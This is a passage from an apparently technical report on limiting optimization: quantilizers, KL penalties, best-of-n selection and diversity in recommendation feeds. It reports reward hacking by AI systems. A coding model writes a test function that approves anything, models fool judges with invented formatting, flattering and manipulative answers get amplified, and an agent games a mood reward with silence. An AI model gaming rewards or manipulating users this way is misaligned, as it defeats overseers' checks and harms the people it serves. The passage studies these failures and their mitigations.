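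If a quantilizer uses a model to predict what each person would choose, a very accurate model might put almost all its probability on one option, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model would spread its probability more widely, but the spread would partly reflect the model's mistakes instead of the person's range of interests.

A low average can also hide a high rate for a few people. Suppose manipulative videos make up 10 percent of what a platform ordinarily shows to 2 percent of its users, and nobody else sees any. The overall rate is 0.2 percent, and a 0.1-quantilizer could raise it to at most 2 percent. That limit would still allow it to show the small group only manipulative videos. This is a realistic concern, because Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to target a minority of the same size. A separate base distribution for each user would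 make the problem visible, but it would protect the vulnerable users only if their base rate were low.

A harmless base distribution can still produce poor results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes this point about a related method, which penalizes distance from a reference policy. If the reference performs badly, staying close to it limits how good the system can become, and weakening the penalty lets the system exploit errors in the proxy. Human behaviour is a reasonable reference for tasks that people do well, but a video feed for a billion viewers has no obvious human equivalent because nobody has ever chosen videos by hand at that scale.

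For more capable agents, Demski and Garrabrant also ask where a trusted distribution would come from, and add that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers. This resembles Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantilizer will rarely build a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under the base distribution. If people would build one once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would build one at most once in 10,000. This answer is weaker for an agent whose ordinary work is writing optimization software, since building a maximizer might then be routine.

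### When copying is safer than quantilizing

The 1/q bound limits harm, but it doesn't ensure that the quantilizer does better than the base distribution overall. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, worked out when it has the best guarantee. He writes the true value of an action as

U(a) + I(a),

where U is the proxy and I is everything the proxy leaves out. People demonstrate the task, and their demonstrations serve as the base distribution. Carey assumes that I averages at least −k over the demonstrations. In other words, people may forget to mention a danger, but they mostly avoid it when they do the task themselves.

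The best strategy then depends on how far the proxy can be wrong in each direction:

| What the proxy may miss | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harm but only limited good | Quantilizing |
| Unlimited good but only limited harm | Maximizing the proxy or copying the demonstrations |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited good | Copying the demonstrations |

In the first case, if the proxy never underrates an action, a quantilizer's average true value is at least

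its average proxy score − k/q.

Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and k is 0.05. The guaranteed value is 4.95 for copying, 9.0 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 4.95 for a 0.01-quantilizer. The 0.01-quantilizer has a higher expected score than the 0.1-quantilizer, but the gain is smaller than the added harm it might do.

The last case in the table shows what can go wrong when hidden good offsets hidden harm. Suppose 1 percent of ordinary videos each do viewers 1,000 units of good that watch time misses, while another 1 percent each do 1,000 units of harm. The two cancel out, so the ordinary feed looks harmless on average and k is zero. If the harmful videos have the longest predicted watch times, a 0.01-quantilizer will show only those, doing an average of 1,000 units of harm per video. The original bound still holds, because the ordinary feed also did 10 units of harm per video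 and the quantilizer does 100 times as much. But the quantilizer no longer shows the good videos that offset the harm. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's work, quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

Which case fits a feed is debatable. Watch time overrates clickbait and underrates a thirty-second clip that teaches someone to recognize a stroke. The first case is a fair approximation if such clips are rare and their benefits are modest compared with the possible harm, but Carey's theorems don't provide a way to check this.

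The more recent *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead assumes that the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is known under a reference policy. Its method chooses the policy with the best worst-case score across all true rewards consistent with that correlation. That score is a provable lower bound on how much the chosen policy improves on the reference policy, provided the chosen policy never does anything that the reference policy never does. Designers no longer have to decide how much good or harm the proxy might miss, but they must estimate the correlation, which requires some independent measure of the true reward.

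### Three games with misleading scores

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy differed from the true score. Each quantilizer was a neural network that learned to imitate only the human attempts with the highest proxy scores. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy.

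| Task | Human attempts | Proxy | True score | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

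The quantilizers got a better true score than the maximizer in all three tasks, but they didn't always beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger values of q improved little on imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Carey's detailed results support only the claim that quantilization beat the maximizer. The abstract says more broadly that it outperforms the baselines on these tasks, and the notes published with the code say that it beat both imitation and reinforcement learning on all three. The results also don't match the theory, which implies that quantilizers should have had their clearest advantage in Video Pinball, the one task in which the proxy could never underrate an attempt.

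Carey notes two gaps between the theorems and the experiments. The networks learned from a sample of human attempts rather than the full base distribution, and they only approximated the quantilizer's choices. A shortage of examples may have made both problems worse. The top 1 percent of attempts was about 38 for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball, and the only clear success was in the task with the most data. Imitating only the best attempts can be worse than imitating them all if there are too few of them to train a network well.

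### When the reward itself is corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that sometimes observe the wrong reward. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. If any reward might be wrong, the robot can't tell whether the sensor is malfunctioning or the shower really is the best place to be. The paper proves that every strategy's worst-case loss is then at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

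The position improves if corruption is rare and good situations are common. Suppose that at most m of N situations have corrupt rewards and that true rewards are spread over the range from 0 to 1, so that at least a tenth of the situations are worth 0.9 or more, for instance. The agent can also reach any situation and stay there. It explores them all, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ. At least (1 − δ)N situations pass this test, and at most m of them are corrupt, so the average true reward is at least

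δ · (1 − m / ((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which guarantees an average reward of (1 − √(m/N))². If 0.1 percent of situations are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 6 percent of the maximum reward. Under the same conditions, a maximizing agent can lose nearly all of it, because a corrupt situation may look best.

Everitt and colleagues illustrated this with a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile appeared to be worth 1 but was really worth nothing, while one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 and the other tiles 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, usually ended up on the corrupt tile:

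| Agent | True reward, 1 goal | True reward, 2 goals | True reward, 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Only the goals and the corrupt tile meet any of the three thresholds, so picking one of them at random should give averages of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72 with one, two and four goals. The results were close to this with two or four goals, but with one goal, two of the three quantilizers fell far short of the prediction. Individual runs also differed widely from the averages, because an agent that settles on one tile gets either a good outcome every time or a bad one every time. Similarly, if a feed made one random choice per user and kept to it, a few people would have a bad feed permanently.

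Softmax Q-learning also chooses at random, favouring actions with higher estimated rewards, but it gained little because it randomizes over actions. If one action leads to a good situation and a hundred lead to the corrupt one, a random action will usually lead to the corrupt one. The quantilizer chooses between the two situations, so it has an even chance of reaching either. The same problem arises in feeds whenever creators copy a successful format. If forty of the top fifty videos are versions of the same gripping clip, a random choice among the fifty will usually show one of them, whereas a random choice among different kinds of video might not.

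Everitt and colleagues extend their method to tasks in which the agent has to keep moving. Their agent chooses among plans that draw their rewards from separate sets of situations. Sampling at random from all high-scoring plans wouldn't help, since many might get their reward from the same corrupt situation. The guarantee is often much weaker, because an agent that spends most of its time travelling gets little reward from any one place. They describe this version as theoretical, since it would have to evaluate every possible fixed plan.

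### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

One critic argues that limiting the length of an optimizer's output would achieve everything that quantilizing does. The critic compares a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ to a perfect optimizer whose plans must fit into about n bits. By this measure, a 0.1-quantilizer corresponds to 3.3 bits and a 0.01-quantilizer to 6.6.

The critic argues that a quantilizer and an optimizer limited to about n bits of output achieve similar scores. If the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, the best n-bit plan has a probability of roughly 1/2ⁿ, so the quantilizer scores at least about as well as that plan. Conversely, a short program can generate a long list of plans that resemble random draws from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of them will be good enough for the quantilizer to consider, and the optimizer can specify such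 a plan with about n bits for its position in the list, plus a fixed number for the program. The critic adds that researchers at MIRI had already found limits on an AI's output unsatisfactory, and concludes that quantilizers fail too.

This establishes that the two pursue the proxy similarly well, but not that they do similar amounts of harm. Two bits are enough to name any of the four kinds of video in the earlier table, so an optimizer with a two-bit output would choose the manipulative clip every time. The corresponding quantilizer, with q = 0.25, would show it 0.8 percent of the time. The length of a plan's description is not a reliable measure of how ordinary the plan is. The comparison would be closer if the optimizer had to choose from a few fresh random draws from the base distribution, as best-of-n does.

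The guarantee weakens quickly as selection gets stronger, because each extra bit of selection doubles the harm that the bound allows. At 20 bits, q is about one in a million, so the bound offers no protection against anything more likely than one in a million under the base distribution. A quantilizer is a poor fit for a task that requires such strong selection, however carefully its designers choose the base.

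### Tests on real users

No published study appears to have tested a quantilizer on real users. LessWrong's page on quantilizers calls them more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey's experiments used human demonstrations, but the systems only played simulated games. Everitt and colleagues' agents moved around a grid.

For a single recommendation, the random draw would be easy to add to a feed that already ranks its candidates, but a trial would be harder to interpret. Its designers would need to know how common manipulative videos are in the base distribution, since a factor of ten could mean two in a thousand or half the feed. They would also have to follow people long enough to see whether their tastes changed, because the bound on each recommendation doesn't determine what happens over a year of recommendations.

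## Does keeping a language model close to its starting behaviour prevent proxy exploitation?

Quantilizers are still mostly theoretical, but developers have long trained assistants under a related limit. They subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. This is meant to keep the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, because scores for unfamiliar answers are less reliable.

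### The KL penalty

Let π₀ be the starting model and r the reward model's score. Training looks for the model π that maximizes

average r(x, y) − β · D(π ‖ π₀),

where D is KL divergence and β is the price of each nat. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give this as the standard objective for training on human feedback. The best solution has a simple form:

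π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if two outputs start equally likely, their new odds depend only on the difference in their scores divided by β.

Suppose a flattering answer and an honest one start out equally likely, and the flattering one scores one point higher. The flattering answer then becomes 2.7 times as likely as the honest one when β = 1, 148 times as likely when β = 0.2, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. A higher β weakens the preference for flattery but never reverses it, because the formula gives a point of error the same weight as a point of real quality.

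### What the penalty does in training

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. One was a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format. The other replaced the check for correctness with a score from a small language model, which knew the right answer but could be fooled. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

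| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a KL penalty, the models learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger one almost stopped solving problems. The penalty prevented that collapse. With the more reliable rule, the penalty had no benefit and lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, according to Ackermann and colleagues, while others keep it because it makes training more stable.

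Their own method, gradient regularization, doesn't limit how far the model moves from its starting behaviour, but discourages parameter settings where small changes would sharply change the reward. They argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy. The method beat the KL penalty in all of these tests, so distance from the starting behaviour is not the only thing worth limiting. They warn that it could also favour a broad region where the proxy is wrong.

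In a second experiment, a KL penalty eliminated cheating but also most of the benefit of training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks if the model wrote its own test function that approved anything. After ordinary training, the model cheated in 42 to 55 percent of answers, depending on its general instructions, and in 54 percent even when those instructions prohibited cheating. With the KL penalty, it never cheated, but its accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

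Zhao and colleagues then trained the model under one set of instructions and penalized only changes in its behaviour under the default instructions. Cheating stayed at or below 0.2 percent. Accuracy was 43 to 45 percent, about the same as with no penalty and higher than the 39 to 42 percent with the ordinary penalty. Accuracy varied by several points between training runs, so the drop in cheating is much better established than the gain in accuracy over the ordinary penalty.

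### Three limits on one scale

These results show how a KL penalty affected particular exploits. We can see what it guarantees by comparing it with a quantilizer and with best-of-n. Suppose a model has very many possible answers, each very improbable, and we rank them by proxy score from the 0th percentile to the 100th.

| Limit | Largest increase in any answer's probability | Average percentile of the pick | KL divergence (nats) |
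|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 times | 95 | 2.30 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 times | 91 | 1.40 |
| KL limit of 1.40 nats | No fixed maximum | Up to 91 | 1.40 |

A 0.1-quantilizer draws evenly from the top tenth of answers, so its picks average the 95th percentile and its divergence is log 10, or about 2.30 nats. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states that best-of-n makes an answer at percentile u, written as a fraction, n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The average percentile is then n/(n + 1), and the earlier formula for best-of-n gives a divergence of 1.40 nats for n = 10.

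Best-of-10 can return an answer only if at least one of the ten draws produces it, so no answer becomes more than ten times as likely. The quantilizer's bound on harm therefore also applies to best-of-10, whose average harm is at most ten times the original model's.

Whether a quantilizer or best-of-n is more efficient depends on which limit we hold fixed. If no answer may become more than ten times as likely, the quantilizer reaches a higher percentile on average. If the KL divergence may not exceed 1.40 nats, the quantilizer has to draw from about the top quarter of answers, and its picks average only the 88th percentile, below best-of-n. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward possible at each level of KL divergence and finds in experiments that best-of-n comes close to it throughout.

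A KL limit gives no comparable protection against a particular bad answer, because it bounds only an average. Raising a one-in-a-million answer to one in a hundred costs

0.01 · log(10,000) + 0.99 · log(0.99) ≈ 0.08 nats,

even though the answer becomes 10,000 times as likely. With the full 1.40 nats, a system could give that answer 13 percent of the time. Best-of-10 has the same divergence but would give it at most once in 100,000 tries.

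A rare answer must score very highly to outweigh a small improvement to all the others, so the scores determine whether an optimizer gains by using its divergence this way.

### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that even a tight limit on KL divergence from the starting model can fail to prevent proxy exploitation. If the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the starting model, then for any target score and any positive KL limit, some policy stays within the limit and beats the target on average.

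Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³. Answers scoring above 1,000 then occur once in a billion tries. Making them occur once in a thousand tries adds at least 1 to the average score and requires a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats from the starting model. Answers scoring above a million initially occur once in 10¹⁸ tries. Making them occur once in a million tries also adds at least 1 to the average, but requires a divergence of only about 0.00003 nats. An optimizer can therefore get the same gain with less and less divergence by favouring rarer, higher-scoring answers.

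If the true value has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly change its average. Almost all of the gain in score is then error. Users get answers about as good as the starting model's, except for a rare one with an extremely inflated score.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, and possibly the true value too. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence or keeps adjusting β to hold it near a target. Under a cap, a model that already exploits the proxy occasionally can raise its score by exploiting it more extremely while its other answers get worse.

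If the proxy has light tails, a limited divergence from the starting model allows only a limited gain in the proxy, and that gain shrinks to zero as the limit tightens. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper bound, loosening the penalty raises the true value without limit. There is therefore little need for a tight penalty in the case where their theorems are most reassuring.

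They then measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the starting model and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

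This is evidence against the worst case for those two models, but it doesn't rule out exploitation. Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny part of the space of possible text, and a light-tailed score suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. Gao and colleagues had also seen true scores fall in ordinary experiments. If reward models generally have light tails, heavy tails can't explain that fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it happens because the errors depend on the true value.

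One of their examples shows how little a reward model's errors need to depend on true quality for optimization to fail. The model judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but is noisy about mediocre ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the noise is large enough that nearly all of the very highest scores go to mediocre answers, so selecting hard for the score brings the true value back to average. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

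### Closeness to an imitator

A language model's starting behaviour is a prediction of what people would write, so a KL penalty keeps the trained model close to an imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this is a much weaker safeguard than keeping the model close to what people would actually write.

A new system can diverge widely from a trusted person even if it stays close to an imitator that is itself close to that person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, but the imitator can't rule it out and assigns it a 1 percent probability. The imitator's divergence from the person, as measured by the quantity its training reduces, is only 0.01 nats. A new system that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 nats from it. But the new system's divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes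 does what the person never would.

The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealized imitator that weighs every possible program as an explanation of a person's behaviour, giving shorter programs more weight. One such program acts just like the person until something unprecedented happens, then does whatever maximizes the reward. No past observation counts against it. If it takes 20 more bits to describe than the program that fits the person best, it keeps at least 1/2²⁰ as much weight, so an optimizer that switches to it diverges from the imitator by at most about 14 nats. After that, the optimizer can keep following the program with almost no further divergence.

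More data about the person barely helps. It makes the next unprecedented event somewhat more complicated to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the safe KL budget grows extremely slowly as data increases.

Today's language models are not ideal reasoners of this kind, so the researchers tested whether a real one, Mixtral, could be diverted in a similar way. Mixtral continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. The researchers trained an agent to write the teacher's lines and rewarded it according to how positive another program rated the student's replies. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by up to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

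With 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the program rated silence as neutral, so each silence earned half marks. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fit in more empty turns. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted that the pattern would continue. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently.

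| Comparison, judged by GPT-3.5 | Judged better |
|---|---|
| Mixtral or the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 85% |
| Mixtral or the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 89% |
| The 10-nat or the 20-nat agent | The 10-nat agent, 82% |

A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour seen once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering an anxious student with silence, so the agent's behaviour probably differed more from people's than from Mixtral's. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, which spread the same budget over more words, so the researchers advise developers to monitor a conversation's total divergence rather than the average per word. They trained only three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

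The proposed remedy is an imitator that can ask for help. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action chances of 5 percent, 2 percent and zero, the imitator gives it zero. When the explanations disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 100 percent, and the remainder is the chance that the imitator stops and asks for help.

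As long as the true explanation is in the set, which the designers can make very likely, this imitator never rates an action as more probable than the person would. Any system within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person, and it cannot take an action the person would never take. Requests for help become rarer over time. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues accept that keeping a system close to human behaviour could also limit one that is capable of outperforming people.

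### Finding the peak

If no fixed divergence is safe in general, developers can instead look for the point where a particular proxy stops helping. Khalaf and colleagues study this for best-of-n and similar methods, which select among a model's answers without changing the model.

Suppose an answer's true value equals its percentile on the proxy, as a fraction, up to the 90th, while everything in the top tenth is an exploit worth nothing. The average true value under best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) · 0.9ⁿ⁺¹:

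| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.005 |

Selection helps up to n = 3, after which exploits dominate. A 0.1-quantilizer would score zero here because it chooses only from the top tenth of outputs, ranked by the proxy.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the true value either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, so it has at most one peak. They describe the familiar rise and fall as inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, and a fall followed by a rise.

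Best-of-n is a coarse control because n must be a whole number. Soft best-of-n, introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ · score). At λ = 0 it ignores the scores, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. As n increases, its results approach the ideal solution of the KL-penalized objective, with λ corresponding to 1/β.

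Khalaf and colleagues add a simpler method, Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a random number of draws. Designers set only the average. When scores are evenly spread, the method's KL divergence from the starting model is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. A developer can therefore imitate many strengths of KL penalty without training a new model for each one.

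Their tuning procedure, HedgeTune, finds the peak for any of the three methods. For soft best-of-n, the peak is where the proxy and the true value stop being correlated among the answers the system would pick. Past the peak, a higher proxy score predicts a worse answer instead of a better one. Developers need a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find this point.

In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top few percent. When that share was 5 percent, well-tuned soft selection beat ordinary best-of-n by 10 percent once n reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the judgments of a larger one, reversing a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among people. They then selected among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning kept the true score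 at its peak in cases where it rose and then fell as optimization increased, but the best setting was no optimization when the proxy was misleading from the start.

This lets developers choose a limit by measurement, but the measurement requires the true value. A stronger reward model or an automatic test can supply that value for some tasks, but neither can determine what a user would endorse on reflection.

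### Two tests from 2026

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider limits on overall divergence too conservative because they discourage every unusual answer, including unusually good ones. Their method lowers an answer's score only when the reward model seems to be handling an unfamiliar kind of answer. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. The larger this network's error on a new answer, the more they subtract from that answer's score, an approach known as pessimism.

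They tested it with best-of-n on three sets of reasoning problems, having trained the second network only on answers to the first. Each cell gives the highest percentage of correct answers at any n, then the percentage at n = 512:

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with pessimism | Pessimism alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
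| Harder mathematics | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| Varied hard reasoning | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Pessimism reduced the decline in every case. But on the two harder sets, the best method was to ignore the reward model's scores and pick the most familiar-looking answer, because the scores were so unreliable that any use of them did harm. More generally, Wang and colleagues recommend in their survey both reducing optimization pressure and reshaping the reward, since reducing pressure does not repair an unreliable reward and a reshaped reward can still fail under extreme pressure.

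In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested soft selection on a simulated robot arm. The robot's model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a second simulation predicted the result of each movement and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers added errors to the second simulation, making the arm respond too weakly or too strongly, or misplacing objects by about ten centimetres.

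Across 60 tasks, choosing the best of 75 candidate movements instead of taking the first raised the share of attempts the robot finished safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. But in some groups of tasks, more candidates made results worse. On the hardest tasks near human hands, when the simulation overstated how responsive the arm was, safe completion fell from 82 percent with 30 candidates to 70 percent with 75, and safety violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. With more movements to choose from, the robot more often picked one that looked safe in the faulty simulation but wasn't.

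Choosing less sharply among the 75 candidates recovered some of the loss:

| Error in the simulation | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, top score | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too responsive | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Objects misplaced | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The table uses a different degree of softness for each error, and no single setting was best throughout. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so the margins of error for safe completion are over three points and the gains are not certain. Khattar and colleagues call soft selection a modest mitigation. Two of soft selection's results were better than the 49.8 percent that the robot achieved by taking the top score from an error-free simulation, possibly because the simulation covered only five steps, which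 makes even a perfect prediction a proxy for finishing the task safely.

### From benchmarks to people

These experiments checked the true value with mathematics answers, hidden program tests, a robot simulator or a larger reward model. None measured whether a person's goals changed or their judgement got worse. Cohen and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because the teacher's reward depended on the student's mood, but the student was a language model.

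The difference matters because an exploit such as a fake test function is very rare in the starting model, whereas flattery may be common. Suppose an assistant already flatters in 20 percent of its answers and the reward model ranks those answers above all others. Flattering every time would then require a KL divergence of only 1.61 nats from the starting model. A 0.1-quantilizer would flatter every time, and best-of-10 would flatter 89 percent of the time. Both methods would stay within their limits, because neither makes any answer more than ten times as likely as it was in the starting model.

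Williams and colleagues showed that training on simulated approval can make an assistant manipulative within a few rounds. A KL penalty might slow this down, but how much it protects users would depend on how rarely the starting model manipulates people, which developers would have to measure separately.

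## How is diversity injected into recommendations, and what does it do to engagement and satisfaction?

An assistant usually gives one answer at a time, but a feed shows a list, so its designers can change the mix as well as the individual choices. Platforms inject diversity, meaning variety beyond what ranking by predicted engagement would give, for three purposes:

- To serve the same engagement goal better. Ten nearly identical videos may each score well and still make a dull list.
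- To gather data. A system can't learn whether someone likes jazz until it has recommended some.
- To hold the engagement goal back. A platform accepts less engagement, even in the long run, so that one kind of content doesn't crowd out the rest.

Adding variety to recommendations is limited optimization only when the purpose is to hold back the pursuit of the system's goal. The same algorithm can also add variety for other purposes, so the test is whether a platform that cared only about long-run engagement would have added as much.

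### Re-ranking a finished list

Platforms usually add variety when they re-rank the scored candidates. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, trace this practice to a 1998 method called maximal marginal relevance. It builds the list one item at a time, always adding the candidate with the highest value of

λ · relevance − (1 − λ) · similarity to the closest item already chosen.

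At λ = 1 similarity has no effect, and lower values put more weight on variety. Suppose a feed must pick three of five videos with λ = 0.7. Any two football videos have a similarity of 0.8, and every other pair has 0.1.

| Video | Relevance | Score for second place | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football goals | 0.90 | Already chosen | Already chosen |
| Football saves | 0.85 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
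| Football interview | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Cooking lesson | 0.70 | 0.460 | Already chosen |
| Piano piece | 0.50 | 0.320 | 0.320 |

Ranking by relevance would give three football videos. The re-ranked list has the goals, the cooking lesson and the saves, which lowers the total relevance by 4 percent. With λ = 0.5, the piano piece would replace the saves, and the reduction would rise to 18 percent.

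A determinantal point process scores whole sets of items instead of adding up penalties one by one. He, He and colleagues, engineers at Pinterest, describe the company's version in *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* (2026). The system fills a square table with each item's relevance on the diagonal and the similarity of each pair elsewhere. It then favours sets whose part of the table has a large determinant, a number that shrinks when items duplicate one another. In a common form, two items with relevance r₁ and r₂ and similarity s get

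r₁² · r₂² · (1 − s²).

The two most relevant football videos score 0.21 together, while the goals and the cooking lesson score 0.39. Two identical videos would score zero, however relevant they were.

Pinterest began using this method in 2021 and replaced it in early 2025 with sliding spectrum decomposition, which works only on a moving window of the feed and penalizes themes that already take up much of it. The newer method takes less computing time, so Pinterest could compare posts in more ways, including by their images and text.

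### Exploring what the system doesn't know

The simplest way to explore is to fill an occasional recommendation slot with a random item. This wastes many slots, because most items in a large catalogue would not interest a given user. A system can waste fewer by exploring where its predictions are least certain.

Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, describe how Facebook Watch, Meta's video service, did this with a method called Thompson sampling:

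1. The system lists creators who are new to the user but popular with people who have similar tastes.
2. For each creator, it counts the videos the user has engaged with and those the user has ignored.
3. It converts these counts into a range of plausible engagement rates, which is wide when there are few data.
4. It draws one rate at random from each creator's range and shows a video by the creator with the highest draw.

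Suppose a user has engaged with six of one creator's ten videos and has never seen another creator's work. If all engagement rates were considered equally likely at first, the untried creator wins the draw 42 percent of the time. After the user ignores three of that creator's videos, the chance falls to 5 percent.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, applied the same idea to a neural network that ranks short videos. They replaced each predicted score with a random draw centred on the prediction, with variance

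σ² · φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ.

Here φ is the list of numbers the network uses to represent a user and video, Σ summarizes the representations in past data, and σ² sets the overall amount of randomness. The variance is larger for less familiar combinations of user and video. In practice, the system's predictions were most uncertain for new and unpopular videos, so these gained the most chances to rise in the ranking.

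### Diversifying by intent

Two videos on different topics may serve the same purpose, and one topic can serve several. Wang and colleagues, who worked with YouTube, therefore diversified by what the user seemed to want at that moment. Their main test used two intents: to explore creators the user hadn't watched before, or to return to familiar ones. A model estimated the probability P(v) of each intent v from signals such as the time of day and the length of the session. The system then gave the top place to the video with the highest value of

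s · (Σᵥ P(v) · Q(v))^γ,

where s is the video's ordinary ranking score, Q(v) is the chance that a user with intent v would enjoy it, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment.

For the next place, the system supposes that the user rejected the first video and revises its estimate of what they want. Say it began with a 60 percent chance that the user wanted someone new, and the first video was by a new creator whom half of such users would enjoy. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the user wants someone new falls to

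0.6 · 0.5 / (0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4) = 43 percent,

so familiar creators now have the advantage. Repeating this for each place makes it more likely that something on the page will suit the user, whichever intent they have.

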